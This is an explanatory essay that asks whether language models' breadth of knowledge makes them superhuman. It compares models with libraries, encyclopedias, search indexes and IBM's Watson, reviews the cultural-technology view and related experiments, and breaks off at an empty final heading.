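# Search engines, encyclopedias and language models: does holding more than any human knows amount to superhuman capability?

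## What libraries, encyclopedias, search engines and language models each do with text

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how text continues. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models and can answer questions on subjects as different as Ottoman land law, sourdough and protein folding. No human has ever had correct information on so many subjects. People dispute whether this makes the models superhuman, since libraries, encyclopedias and search engines also contain far more than anyone could learn, and hardly anyone has considered them superhuman minds.

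Much of the dispute comes from conflating breadth with capability. *Breadth* is how many subjects a person, store or system can supply correct information on. *Capability* is the ability to do tasks, including ones whose answers are not already written down. Language models plainly have great breadth, and the disagreement is over whether that breadth is evidence of capability.

The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, once treated holding a large amount of knowledge as an ability in its own right. Its *State-of-the-art AI capabilities vs humans* (2023) sorts AI abilities by how they compare with people's, and the top group includes the amount of knowledge in GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, alongside chess and other games. Much of the list is now out of date, but the knowledge entry was odd from the start. Unlike the chess entry, it was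 based on how much a system contained rather than how well it performed a task, and national libraries would have met that standard before computers existed.

### How much the stores hold

The Library of Congress describes itself as the largest library in the world in its *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026). Its *General Information* page lists more than 178.2 million items for fiscal year 2023, including 78.5 million manuscripts, 15.7 million photographs, 5.8 million maps and 25.77 million catalogued books. Someone who read a book a day would need about seventy thousand years to finish the catalogued books alone.

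The Library of Congress was once small enough for one person to read. In 1815 it bought Thomas Jefferson's collection of roughly 6,500 volumes, which doubled its size. A determined reader could finish those in eighteen years at one volume a day, and Jefferson may have come close to reading them all. The French national library was already too large for that. After the Revolution's confiscations from nobles and clergy, it held over 300,000 volumes, which would take eight centuries to read at the same pace.

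English Wikipedia has more than seven million articles and about five billion words. Reading it all at an ordinary speed for eight hours a day would take over a century. The other language editions bring the total above sixty million articles. Web indexes are larger still. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) put Google's index at about 400 billion documents, a 2023 figure, out of trillions of pages on the web.

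### From the catalogue to the inverted index

Readers use a library's catalogue to find out where a book is. Cataloguers record each book's author, title and subjects, and give it a number that fixes its place on the shelf. Jefferson sorted his own books under Memory, Reason and Imagination, a division he took from Francis Bacon, with 44 subdivisions. According to doc.surf's *Library of Congress*, the Library of Congress used this scheme until the late nineteenth century, then replaced it with its own. Under either scheme, a person has to look at each book and decide what it is about, and the reader has to find the answer in it. Anyone who wants an answer instead of a book needs a librarian. Staff at the Library of Congress responded to more than 681,000 reference requests in fiscal 2023, a figure that includes direct use of research reports they had already written for Congress.

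Contributors to an encyclopedia read the sources in advance and condense them into articles, which editors check. Everyone who looks up a heading gets the same text. On Wikipedia the editors are volunteers, who must be able to trace each claim to a published source. They may not combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states, a practice Wikipedia calls *synthesis*. A reader whose question requires combining two articles has to do that alone.

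A search engine works on text that nobody has condensed or classified. Its crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, copies what it finds, and the engine then builds an *inverted index*. An ordinary record goes from a document to the words in it. The inverted index goes from each word to the documents that contain it, like the index at the back of a book but for every word. Suppose the whole web consisted of three documents:

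- Document 1: "the library bought old maps"
- Document 2: "the museum sold old books"
- Document 3: "the library sold maps and bought maps"

Leaving out "the" and "and", the index looks like this:

| Word | Documents |
|---|---|
| library | 1, 3 |
| museum | 2 |
| bought | 1, 3 |
| sold | 2, 3 |
| old | 1, 2 |
| books | 2 |
| maps | 1, 3 (twice) |

For the query "library sold", the engine fetches two short lists, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and keeps document 3, which appears in both. It never has to scan the documents, so the method still works with billions of them.

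Usually far too many documents match, or none matches completely, so the engine also has to rank them. A classic scoring rule multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a document by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more. Take the query "museum maps". "Museum" occurs in one document of three and has a weight of log 3, about 1.10; "maps" occurs in two and has a weight of log 1.5, about 0.41. Document 2, about the museum that sold books, ranks first with 1.10, followed by document 3 with 0.81 for its two mentions of maps and document 1 with 0.41, although no document has anything to do with museum maps. Google's founders improved on such scores in 1998 by also counting the links that point to a page, with more weight for links from pages that are themselves well linked. Today's engines add many more signals.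 In its classic form, though, a search engine does *retrieval*, which means that it returns a passage somebody already wrote.

### Watson

In February 2011 a machine built largely on search beat the two most successful players of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which the clues are full of puns and indirect hints. The machine was IBM's Watson. It had no internet connection. It worked from about 200 million pages of stored text, including encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books, and went through each clue in roughly these steps:

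1. It parsed the clue and looked for the type of thing the clue was after, such as a city or a president.
2. It turned the clue into several queries and ran them against the stored text.
3. It pulled candidate answers out of the passages and document titles that came back, often hundreds of them.
4. It searched again for evidence on each promising candidate, and more than a hundred separate scoring programs rated the match. One compared dates, another checked whether the candidate was the right type of thing, others measured how closely a passage resembled the clue.
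5. It combined the scores, with weights it had learned from old *Jeopardy!* questions, into one confidence figure per candidate. If the best figure was high enough, Watson pressed the buzzer.

Over two games Watson won $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. Part of that margin came from the buzzer, which Watson could press faster and more consistently than a human could. Its best-known mistake shows fairly well how it worked. Under the heading "U.S. Cities", the clue asked for the city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer is Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, adding a row of question marks to show its low confidence. IBM's engineers explained that Watson had learned to give category headings little weight because the headings in many past games had been poor guides to the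 type of answer.

IBM then used the Watson name for medical products. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson system for advising on cancer treatment and shelved it before it was used with patients. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York trained a second product, Watson for Oncology. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported, from internal IBM documents, that the training had relied on a small number of invented cases and that the system had produced unsafe recommendations. Watson for Oncology did better at a hospital in Bengaluru, where its advice agreed with a panel of specialists in 93 per cent of 638 breast cancer cases, though agreement with doctors does not show that patients did any better. IBM sold most of the health business in 2022.

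IBM's researchers had found that about 95 per cent of *Jeopardy!* answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and Watson's engineers had tuned every part of the system to that game. Watson found candidate answers in text and then scored them. This method works very well when the answer is a short string that is certain to appear in the text, but the right treatment for a particular patient is not the title of an article.

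### What a language model does instead

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and keeps no list of documents. Its one basic operation is to take some text and assign a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9, spread most of the rest over words like "a" and "located", and give almost none to unrelated words like "sourdough".

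In training, the program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text and computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave that token. The penalty is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. The program then adjusts its *parameters*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, very slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting text is closely related to compressing it, which some researchers regard as a route to understanding. The developers could delete every training document afterwards and the model would answer as before, since the parameters hold everything it has kept.

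The model writes an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running again on the longer text. The text it runs on is its *context*, which includes the question, the conversation so far and any supplied documents. In ordinary use, the parameters stay fixed while the context changes with every request.

A model with only this training is awkward to use, because a plausible continuation of a question is often another question. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems and computer code. Libraries have no equivalent to this further training.

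A *closed-book* answer comes from a language model's parameters alone. LLMpedia is a research project in which language models write a whole encyclopedia this way, without looking anything up. Its article *Library of Congress*, by OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini, puts the collection at "170 million+ items". Another LLMpedia article on the Library, by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives over 173 million items and more than 32 million catalogued books. The Library's own figures are 178.2 million items and 25.77 million books. Both totals are a little low, as they would be if most of the training text came from earlier years. The book count is more than six million too high, perhaps because some source included other printed matter. Readers can't tell from the article where the error came from, whereas they can trace a wrong figure in a library book to a specific page.

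A model that answers a closed-book question wrongly may still contain the information. In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models simulate a search by writing both the query and the "results" from their own parameters. They counted a question as answered if at least one of many attempts was right. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining two or more facts, a small model with eight billion parameters scored about 35 per cent with one attempt per question and 87.2 per cent with 1,024. Some of the extra correct answers must be lucky guesses, given so many tries at a short answer, but a good part of the gap is probably information that the model contains and does not reliably produce. Taking the most common answer across attempts did not reliably select the right one. By contrast, a query to a conventional index finds a word every time if the index contains it.

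The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented* answering, in which a search runs first and the model writes its answer with the results in its context. GPT-5-mini could have copied the right number if the Library's own page had been in its context. Watson also searched first, but its candidate answers had to come from its stored text. A language model can write a sentence that is in none of the documents, and that sentence may be a useful synthesis or a mistake.

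### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

The products increasingly overlap. Google and Bing now put a model's summary above their links, and research that Lorente and Gardhouse cite found that people who see one click through to other sites about half as often. In *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, Newlen (2026) told a House subcommittee as Acting Librarian of Congress that the Library was piloting AI tools to help create catalogue records. The Library has also asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform, on which it would train one model on legislation and another on its bibliographic data. ChatGPT has had web search since October 2024. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, an average of 185.6 million people in the European Union used that feature each month in the half-year to September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier.

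European regulators had to decide how to classify ChatGPT because of numbers like these. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, puts extra duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and that returns results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) concludes that this definition covers a service that synthesises answers, where older engines return links.

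Lorente and Gardhouse agreed, and extended the answer to ChatGPT with search switched off. They accept that training compresses patterns into parameters, so that a piece of information no longer has an identifiable source. But they give more weight to the service itself, which takes open questions on any subject and meets the same need. They argue that excluding it because of how it works internally would put form over substance. The legal scholar Joan Barata had objected, in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, that only some features of ChatGPT are search in any strict sense, and that giving an elaborated answer differs from helping someone search.

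The European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine on 31 August 2026, with a compliance deadline of January 2027, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission said ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

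It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the chat function does not necessarily search the web, and they leave open whether it will ever come under the rules in its own right. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) writes that a request for the names of the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Stan adds that the label "platform" would have been awkward. Platforms have some protection from liability because their users supply the content, so the label would have implied that a model's output is other people's material.

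Lorente and Gardhouse's test may be sensible for a regulator, who cares about what reaches the public. It helps less with the question of breadth, because a reference librarian also takes open questions on any subject and meets the same need without being an index.

### The precedent argument

The comparison with older stores often comes up as a quick put-down of AI enthusiasm. Spelled out, it is a proper argument:

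1. Libraries, encyclopedias and search engines exceeded any human in breadth.
2. That breadth was not capability.
3. A language model's breadth is of the same kind.
4. So a language model's breadth is not capability.

The numbers support the first premise. The conclusion follows if "of the same kind" means alike in whatever respect keeps a library's breadth from being capability. That conclusion is narrower than people who use the argument sometimes suppose. It rules out inferring that a model "is more capable than anyone" from the fact that it "contains more than anyone knows", but it doesn't weaken evidence from tasks the model has done. PauseAI would have to remove the amount of knowledge from its list but could keep chess.

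A critic can deny premise 2, that the older stores' breadth was not capability, by citing Watson. It was a body of text with search and scoring on top, and it beat the best human players at what most people would call a test of knowledge and wit. A defender can reply that the capability lay in the scoring machinery, since 200 million pages on a disk win nothing by themselves. I.B.M.'s trouble in medicine fits this reply, because a much larger supply of medical text did not make up for machinery that engineers had built for a quiz. But the reply depends on being able to separate the store from the machinery. Engineers could do that with Watson, but a language model uses the same parameters for both jobs, so the defender has to show that the separation still makes sense there.

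Premise 3 holds that a model's breadth is of the same kind. The essayist Venkatesh Rao gives a reason to deny this in *Strange Knowledgeability*. Diderot's eighteenth-century *Encyclopédie* had one way in, the alphabet. Rao argues that a language model gives useful answers from nearly any direction a person approaches it, in whatever terms that person happens to think. In the three-document web above, the index put the museum's book sale first for "museum maps". A language model with the same three sentences in its context can reply that none of them mentions maps at a museum, and that the library is the better place to ask. Someone who holds that models are a cultural technology, a tool for passing on what people have already thought, can answer that the model is still a catalogue, though a much better one. Rao's observation does not rule that out, because a model could make what people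 have written easier to access without its answers containing anything people had not already written.

Premise 3 can also fail in a way less flattering to language models. Breadth, as defined here, covers only correct information, so a model that confidently misstates what six million books say may have less breadth on some subjects than a well-edited encyclopedia.

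## The view that a language model is a new kind of library

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how young children learn, and her collaborators give the fullest defence of premise 3, that a model's breadth is of the same kind as a library's. They class language models as *cultural technologies*, tools that pass on what people have already thought or made. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) puts writing, print, libraries, the internet and language itself in the same class. Eunice Yiu gave a shorter version in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, calling the models "a new form of library or search engine".

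Yiu and colleagues base their case on the difference between passing information on and finding it out. People find things out by observing the world, acting on it and dropping the ideas that fail, but they can pass information on without doing any of this. Children who watch an adult perform a complicated procedure often copy every step, including steps that contribute nothing, so the procedure survives even if nobody involved knows why it works. On this account, training a language model passes information on in the same way, because it penalizes the model less for matching what people wrote, whether or not they were right. Yiu and colleagues dislike the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements because it suggests that the model can normally tell true from false.

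They accept that cultural technologies can produce some novelty. Wikipedia's editors produce articles that none of them could have written alone, and anyone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can work out that a taller ladder reaches a higher one. They treat such novelty as filling in between known points. They doubt that learning from text can take a model far beyond those points, and they ran experiments to test this.

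### More than a catalogue

The best-known statement of the view is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. It compares models with library catalogues, internet search and Wikipedia, which all summarise what people have written. But it acknowledges that models also reorganise what they contain, and in this respect it compares them with markets and bureaucracies.

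Farrell and colleagues think a language model condenses written culture, much as a market price condenses what thousands of people know and want into one number. The price leaves out most of the detail, but a builder who sees copper become more expensive can use less of it without knowing about the strike at the mine. Government statistics do something similar to a population. Farrell and colleagues borrow the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of a language model to a blurry JPEG, an image file that has lost some of its detail. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, as well as with the workers whose ratings shaped the model's style.

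This concedes more than it seems to. The precedent argument depends on stores like the Library of Congress, which held an enormous breadth of knowledge but could do nothing with it. Markets fit that description much less well, because they coordinate production on a scale that no individual could plan. Farrell and colleagues also expect that models could help find patterns "invisible to any particular human", and they say that calling models cultural technologies implies they are likely to be more important.

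They firmly reject the idea that models are intelligent *agents*. An agent, in their description, perceives a changing world and acts on it, revises its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and designs new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine could never do this, but they say that large models are a different sort of thing and that "scaling will not change this", meaning that more data and computing power won't turn a large model into an agent.

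Agency differs from capability, though. A chess program has no goals outside the board and still beats every human player. Someone could accept everything in the *Science* paper about agents and still think that a model's breadth lets it do things no person can. A defender who wants to get from that paper to the precedent argument must also claim that models can't do much that people haven't already done. Cosma Shalizi, the statistician among the four, comes closest to claiming this.

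### Sampling from smoothed text

*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) describes a language model as a statistical estimate of the text on the internet. A prompt picks out a part of that text, and the answer is a random sample of what tends to come next.

The obvious difficulty is that most prompts have never appeared before. Suppose the training text contains just three relevant sentences:

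- "The cat drank the milk"
- "The kitten drank the milk"
- "The engineer drank the coffee"

Someone now types "The tabby drank the". A program that only counts exact matches finds none and has no answer. Statisticians get round this by *smoothing*, which means borrowing from similar cases. Write s for how similar each stored context is to the new one. The probability of a next word is then

P(word) = (sum of s over the contexts that this word followed) ÷ (sum of s over all contexts).

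If "tabby" has a similarity of 0.9 to "cat", 0.8 to "kitten" and 0.1 to "engineer", "milk" gets 1.7/1.8 of the weight, or about 94 per cent, and "coffee" gets the other 6 per cent. The answer is sensible even though nobody wrote the sentence. A real model keeps no such list and has to learn in training what counts as similar. Shalizi points out that *attention*, the part of a model that sets the weight of each piece of the context, is mathematically this kind of smoother. Smoothing discards information, because a model that treats two contexts as alike ignores the differences between them.

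He concludes that models have no beliefs or goals and don't reason or plan, even when they appear to. He thinks worrying that one will turn into an uncontrollable intelligence makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

Shalizi's statistics accurately describe the first stage of training, but they support less than he concludes from them. A program that answers a hard question correctly is also sampling from a distribution of text. Whether it can do the same for questions nobody has answered depends on how well the similarities it has learned apply to them, which the formula doesn't determine. Developers also train models further, on ratings and on problems with checkable results, to move their output away from what an average internet page would contain. Shalizi mentions the possibility of such deliberate shifts in a note and calls it huge,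 but doesn't discuss it further.

### Stored intellect and live intelligence

The other half of Shalizi's case comes from the historian Jacques Barzun, who distinguished intellect from intelligence in *The House of Intellect* (1959). For Barzun, intelligence belongs to a living individual and dies with that person unless they put it into some lasting form. Intellect is the common stock of symbols, habits and chains of reasoning that builds up when people do this, and anybody can pick it up. His main example is the alphabet. Inventing it took a series of intelligent acts, but millions of people who could never have invented it learn it easily, while Charlemagne, who was highly intelligent, never learned it.

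According to Shalizi, language models have absorbed nearly all the formulas, templates and stereotypes in written culture, so they offer intellect in Barzun's sense but not creative intelligence. He doesn't mean this as an insult. Scientific papers follow a rigid pattern because readers want to find the methods quickly, and much competent human work consists of applying patterns that someone else devised.

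In the workshop slides *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) calls models "mechanized intellect". He rejects talk of "geniuses in a data-center" and says models aren't original, problem-solving intelligence. He also says they do more than repeat their training text and produce things they could never have memorized. He calls this retrieval and synthesis. On one slide he comments on a description that is all wrong about him but "100% right about a lot of people like me", roughly as a smoothed estimate of a statistician would be.

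Barzun's distinction is a good one, but it doesn't show that models are like libraries. Intellect includes methods, and carrying out a method can give new answers. A child who has learned long division didn't invent the procedure but can use it to divide two numbers that nobody has divided before, which a textbook can't do. If a model can carry out the procedures in its training text, and not only recite them, then mechanized intellect is already capability in the sense used here, because it covers tasks whose answers nobody has written down.

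### Coarse-grainings

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi restated the view, describing language models as "no more than" coarse-grainings of their training text, and "also no less". A *coarse-graining*, a term from the study of complex systems, is a simplified description that keeps the main features of something complicated and drops the rest. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission, which let each animal tell who would probably beat whom without remembering every fight. Human societies need much larger coarse-grainings, such as censuses and prices.

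The new vocabulary draws attention to what is lost in a simplification and who gains from the loss. Grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The grades left out all the differences between loads of the same grade. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought from the farmers, mixed just enough good wheat into a poor batch to lift it into a better grade, and kept the difference in price.

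Farrell and Shalizi expect the losses in language models to fall on whatever is rare, because training a statistical model to do well on average makes its results better in common cases and worse in unusual ones. They expect poor performance on anything "genuinely novel", and they warn that a model may give no sign that it has reached such a case. This view can be tested, because a model that is only a coarse-graining of existing text should do well on familiar problems and get noticeably worse as problems become stranger.

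### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Gopnik's group had already tried something like this with household objects. Their early draft, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), uses the example of holding a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve. The choices are a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. The pot would keep the heat off a person's hand even though it has nothing to do with coffee, while the lid goes with coffee but doesn't help. In the published version, the task is to draw a circle without a compass, and the choices are a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove.

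Yiu and colleagues asked two questions about each set of objects. The first was which object goes best with the usual tool, and the answer is the lid or the ruler. They called this imitation, since word associations are enough to get it right. The second, which they called innovation, was which object would do the job. They tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models, which were given the questions as text. Each model was given every problem six times, with the options in a different order each time.

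| | Which goes with the tool? | Which would do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3–7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Guessing would give about 33 per cent, so text-davinci-003, with 8.9 per cent, wasn't choosing at random. It kept picking the associated object, which is the mistake we would expect from a program that works by association. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the library view in the experiment.

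But text-davinci-003 dates from 2022, and GPT-4, released a few months later, scored more than eight times as high. Yiu and colleagues added GPT-4 to the published version, where they also changed the draft's description of models from "much less capable" than people to "less capable". They still concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, interpret the same scores differently. GPT-4 was 9.3 points behind the children, but the children were 10.5 points behind the adults, and nobody concluded that children can't innovate. Gjerde's team then wrote twenty new problems, so that no model could have seen them, and made them harder by including two tempting wrong objects in each. One problem was to take a hot cake out of the oven without mittens, choosing from a saucepan lid,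 a chef's hat, a balloon and a beach towel.

A hundred British adults chose the right object 85.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 12 to 14 points lower when it had to name an object straight away. When it was instructed to assess each object separately before choosing, it scored 85 per cent, about the same as the adults. GPT-3.5 remained far behind. So GPT-4o's parameters contained the information needed to see that a towel will protect a hand, but the model used it reliably only when it wrote out the comparison. Most of the participants told Gjerde and colleagues that they had pictured the objects, which suggests that people and models got similar scores in different ways.

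Models from 2025 have done much worse on a harder test of the same type. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains 14,000 household problems in which a model has to name both the right object and the part of it to use, such as the tip of a key for cutting open a sealed box. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the right object 52 per cent of the time, and both the right object and the right part only 18 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B, a small Chinese model, did better on both measures, with 62 and 26 per cent. Models did better when the unusual use was relatively common, as Farrell and Shalizi would predict.

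These low scores are hard to interpret. Qian and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write the problems and the answer key, which allows exactly one right answer per problem. They had a language model check that no other object was clearly better, but a sensible person could still prefer a different object, or a different part of the same one, and be marked wrong. The main results compare ten models but include no human score, so 18 per cent could mean that models are bad at improvising with tools, or that the answer key excludes reasonable answers.

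### The blicket machine

Gopnik's other experiment is closer to science. A *blicket detector* is a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are placed on it. These blocks are called "blickets", an invented word, and can't be identified by their appearance. One blicket is enough to set off some machines, while others require several at once. Four-year-olds who could play freely with a virtual version worked out how it behaved and then made it go.

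Yiu and colleagues described the children's trials in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA, and asked which blocks were blickets. The models didn't find the rule. Some of them cited the team's own published blicket papers as the source of their answers, which fits the view that a language model is a kind of library.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which later models reliably recognised machines that any single blicket can activate and made mistakes on machines that need several at once. Human adults have the same weakness, but young children don't, apparently because they are less attached to the usual kind of explanation.

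In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), again including Gopnik, let both adults and models run their own tests. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" to make the published studies less useful. With four objects, there were 16 possible sets of nexioms, and two possible rules for each set made 32 possible explanations. Someone who could halve the list with every test would need five tests. Success meant naming exactly the right objects and the right rule.

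| | All nexioms needed | Any nexiom will do |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 was right 92 per cent of the time on the harder rule and the adults 67 per cent, so Samiei and colleagues understate its result when they write that the best models approach human accuracy. They add that strong models stay below the "top" humans, but they chose those six people per rule from the ones who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The six were more efficient on the harder rule, needing 8.5 tests on average, compared with 10.4 for GPT-5's successful attempts and 11.2 for those of adults in general.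 GPT-5's 24 attempts were six arrangements repeated four times, which makes them weaker evidence than 24 different problems.

One more group of adults proposed tests like the others but saw the results of another person's tests. On the harder rule, only 12 per cent of them identified the right objects, compared with 69 per cent of those who saw their own results. This fits Gopnik's long-standing position that people learn about causes by acting and watching what happens. GPT-5 did the same in this experiment, choosing a combination, reading the outcome in its context and choosing again.

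GPT-5 can't have retrieved the answer, because no document says which two of the four objects light up this particular machine. A defender of the library view can fairly reply that the method came from text, since the internet is full of advice on testing one thing at a time, and that 32 explanations is a tiny number. But a library of books on experimental design still needs a reader to run the experiment. The library view explains well enough here where a model's methods come from, but it is wrong to claim that a model can only give back answers people have already found, as even this small problem shows.

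Gopnik's side can also reply that Yiu and colleagues asked what a system can learn from text alone. They said that systems trained by acting and getting results come closer to how children learn. Developers now train models by trial and error on checkable tasks, and the experiment can't show how much of GPT-5's performance comes from that training and how much comes from text. If the trial and error made the difference, the original claim about text could still be true, but it would no longer describe the products people use.

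### How a new sentence gets its meaning

Philosophers have a different worry about the library view. Photocopiers and printing presses reproduce sentences that people wrote, while language models write new ones. If a model is only a tool for transmission, it is odd that its new sentences mean anything.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald defend the view before raising a problem for it. They call their version *bibliotechnism*, from the Greek for "book" and "skill". On this view, language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in their output must be *derivative*, or second-hand. They use a series of machines to show how output could have meaning of this kind.

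1. A page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a broken photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because a chain of causes connects it to a name that an author wrote.
2. An *n-gram model* chooses each word by looking at the words just before it and at what followed them in its source text. If it looks back a thousand words, it will simply copy, like the photocopier.
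3. If it looks back at nothing and draws single words at random, each word keeps its meaning, but a sentence doesn't get one. Should "Shakespeare was born in 1564" come up by luck, it is like a sentence that the wind has blown into sand.
4. A program takes a sentence and swaps each name in it for another from its source text. Out comes "Plato was born in 1564". This is new and false, and it clearly means something, because the program has carried over the structure of the original along with the words.

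On this view, a language model is like the name-swapping program but far more elaborate. It reliably produces text that people can understand because it learned from such text, and it would produce gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish. This dependence on the training text makes the model's new sentences coherent and lets them inherit their meaning.

This account of meaning is convincing, but it gives little support to the precedent argument. The sentence "Plato was born in 1564" takes its meaning from earlier sentences, yet it makes a claim that nobody had made before. If the program had produced a true claim that nobody knew, that would have been a discovery, even though its words also took their meaning from earlier sentences.

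Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem about new names. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre, but nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so no chain of causes leads from the new name back to an author who used it for him. The problem is sharper if someone asks a model to draw a picture out of keyboard characters, name the parts and then describe the picture using those names, because there was nothing for the names to refer to before the model drew it.

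A bibliotechnist has to find a human intention that gives the name its reference. It could come from the people who rated the model's answers in training, but models without that training can probably produce names that refer too. It could come from the developers, just as a thermometer's maker intends its readings to stand for temperatures that nobody has yet thought of. But then the same model would produce meaningless text if another team had built it only to measure the probability of sentences, which seems wrong. It could come from the person who wrote the prompt, but a random generator might have produced the same prompt by chance. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising answer. Its weakness is that readers can also make sense of writing made by the wind in sand, or learn about tomorrow's weather from a frog whose croak happens to sound like "rain".

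Their own solution depends on *interpretationism*, the theory that something has beliefs and desires exactly when attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. A good explanation must make accurate predictions in many different circumstances, and people must be able to work out those predictions easily. "My friend wants coffee" meets this standard, but "the apple wants to reach the ground" doesn't, because it adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. If attributing beliefs and desires to a language model explains its behaviour well enough, the model can intend "Marion Starlight" to mean Robespierre, much as a novelist could, and the puzzle is solved.

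Many philosophers reject interpretationism, and models sometimes behave in ways that beliefs and desires explain badly. Lederman and Mahowald stress that even very simple creatures could meet the theory's standard for having beliefs and desires, which requires neither consciousness nor intelligence. On their account, a model might be more like a librarian than a library, but that wouldn't show how good a librarian it is.

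Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, take the tool comparison further than bibliotechnists need to. They write that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. Someone who watches green, yellow and red light repeat on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that there is a traffic light outside, and they hold that no amount of prediction adds up to understanding what makes things happen. This is a fair point about watching, but it applies less well to a model that can run its own tests. They would answer that models perform only our tasks, never their own. Even if models know nothing in this sense, they could still outperform people, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic.

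### The store as a superintelligence

Some people accept the library view but reject premise 2, that the breadth of the older stores of knowledge did not amount to capability. The economic historian Brad DeLong republished Shalizi's *Aware of All Internet Traditions* with an introduction in which he says that people have been building the real superintelligence since about 3000 BC, when writing and calculation began to join separate minds into a single "anthology intelligence". He sees language models as a fast front end to it.

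This view is partly right. No individual could design an airliner from scratch, but societies with libraries do it routinely. Farrell and Shalizi adopt DeLong's term and say that markets, bureaucracies and democracy make the coordination possible. But the superhuman capability belongs to the books and the people together, since a library without people doesn't design anything. Premise 2 therefore survives if it is only about the library's contents.

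DeLong's point is still a problem for the precedent argument, because it suggests that a shared store and many limited workers can together be superhuman. The workers may not have to be people. Shalizi retells a story about the Logic Theorist, an early program for proving theorems in logic. In January 1956 its inventors, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, were still waiting for their computer, so they wrote the program on index cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out the instructions on one card when called on. The group, whose youngest member was nine, proved the theorems. Shalizi uses the story to show how hard it is to tell an organisation from a program. It also shows that a stack of cards can prove theorems once something carries out the instructions on them.

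DeLong thinks models have one advantage over a catalogue. He says the hardest part of a problem is often choosing which earlier thinker or tradition to follow, and a model can compare the question with a vast number of them almost at once. He doesn't test this judgement, but if it is right, a model's breadth of knowledge contributes directly to its capability.

### What would count against the view

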